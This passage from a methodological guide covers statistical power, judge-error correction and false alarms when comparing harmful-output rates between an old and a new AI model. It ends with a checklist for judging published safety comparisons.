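| Sensitivity 90% on both models, both outputs harmful on 1.5% of prompts | 1,052 | 93% |
| Same, but both harmful on only 1% | 1,248 | 89% |
| Sensitivity 90% on the old model, 70% on the new | 1,366 | 86% |
| Sensitivity 80% on both | 1,523 | 82% |
| Sensitivity 80% on both, both harmful on only 1% | 1,719 | 77% |

If the developer gives the first row a 50% chance and the third and fourth rows 25% each, the minimum of 1,052 prompts has an assurance of only 73%. Using 1,600 prompts raises it to 89%. At the earlier prices of 5 cents for an output with its judge label and $5 for a human label, the test costs about $4,300.

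Reading 20% of the passed outputs, instead of the 10% used earlier, lowers the false-alarm rate. Suppose both models have a harm rate of 3%, but the judge catches 90% of the old model's harms and 70% of the new one's. With a 10% sample and 1,641 prompts (enough for 80% power in the first row's conditions), the test reports a false change about 8% of the time, because the usual standard error is too small when reviewers find none of the missed harms. With a 20% sample and 1,600 prompts, the false-alarm rate is about 5%. These figures are approximate, so the developer should confirm them by simulation before paying for labels.

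As a final check, the developer can draw two separate sets of outputs from the old model and run the whole procedure on them as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test of this kind. A significant difference may be due to chance or to a mistake in the sampling, labelling or analysis. The test cannot show whether the judge treats the new model differently, because it includes none of the new model's outputs.

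### A checklist for published comparisons

Arawjo cites a survey which found that only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks reported any statistics, so many published comparisons will fail at least some of these checks.

- The report defines harm and states the smallest change that matters, and the evaluators fixed both before seeing the results.
- It gives the number of prompts, the number of independent sources they came from and the number of outputs per prompt. "10,000 outputs" could mean 100 prompts answered 100 times.
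- Both models ran with the same settings. When Beyer and colleagues varied only the formatting, filtering and numerical precision of one automated attack on a small model, its measured success rate ranged from 71% to 85% even with the system prompt in place.
- The same version of the judge, with the same instructions and cut-off, labelled both models' outputs.
- The report gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with counts and intervals. Accuracy or agreement alone is not enough.
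- The people who checked the judge read some of the outputs it passed, and didn't know its verdicts or which model wrote each output.
- The analysis fits the design. It compares shared prompts in pairs, groups repeated outputs and related prompts, and uses an exact or mid-p test when few prompts differ.
- The planned sample size allows for judge errors. If there was no plan, the report states the smallest true change that the test could reliably detect.
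- The report gives the difference in harm rates with a confidence interval, both before and after correction for judge errors.
- It states how large a difference in the judge's false-positive rate between the two models would overturn the result. A reader can estimate this from the lower end of the interval for the apparent difference.
- It discloses how many models, versions, judges and harm categories the evaluators compared, and whether they looked at the results before deciding when to stop.
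- A claim that safety has not worsened rests on a margin chosen in advance, and the interval excludes any deterioration larger than that margin.
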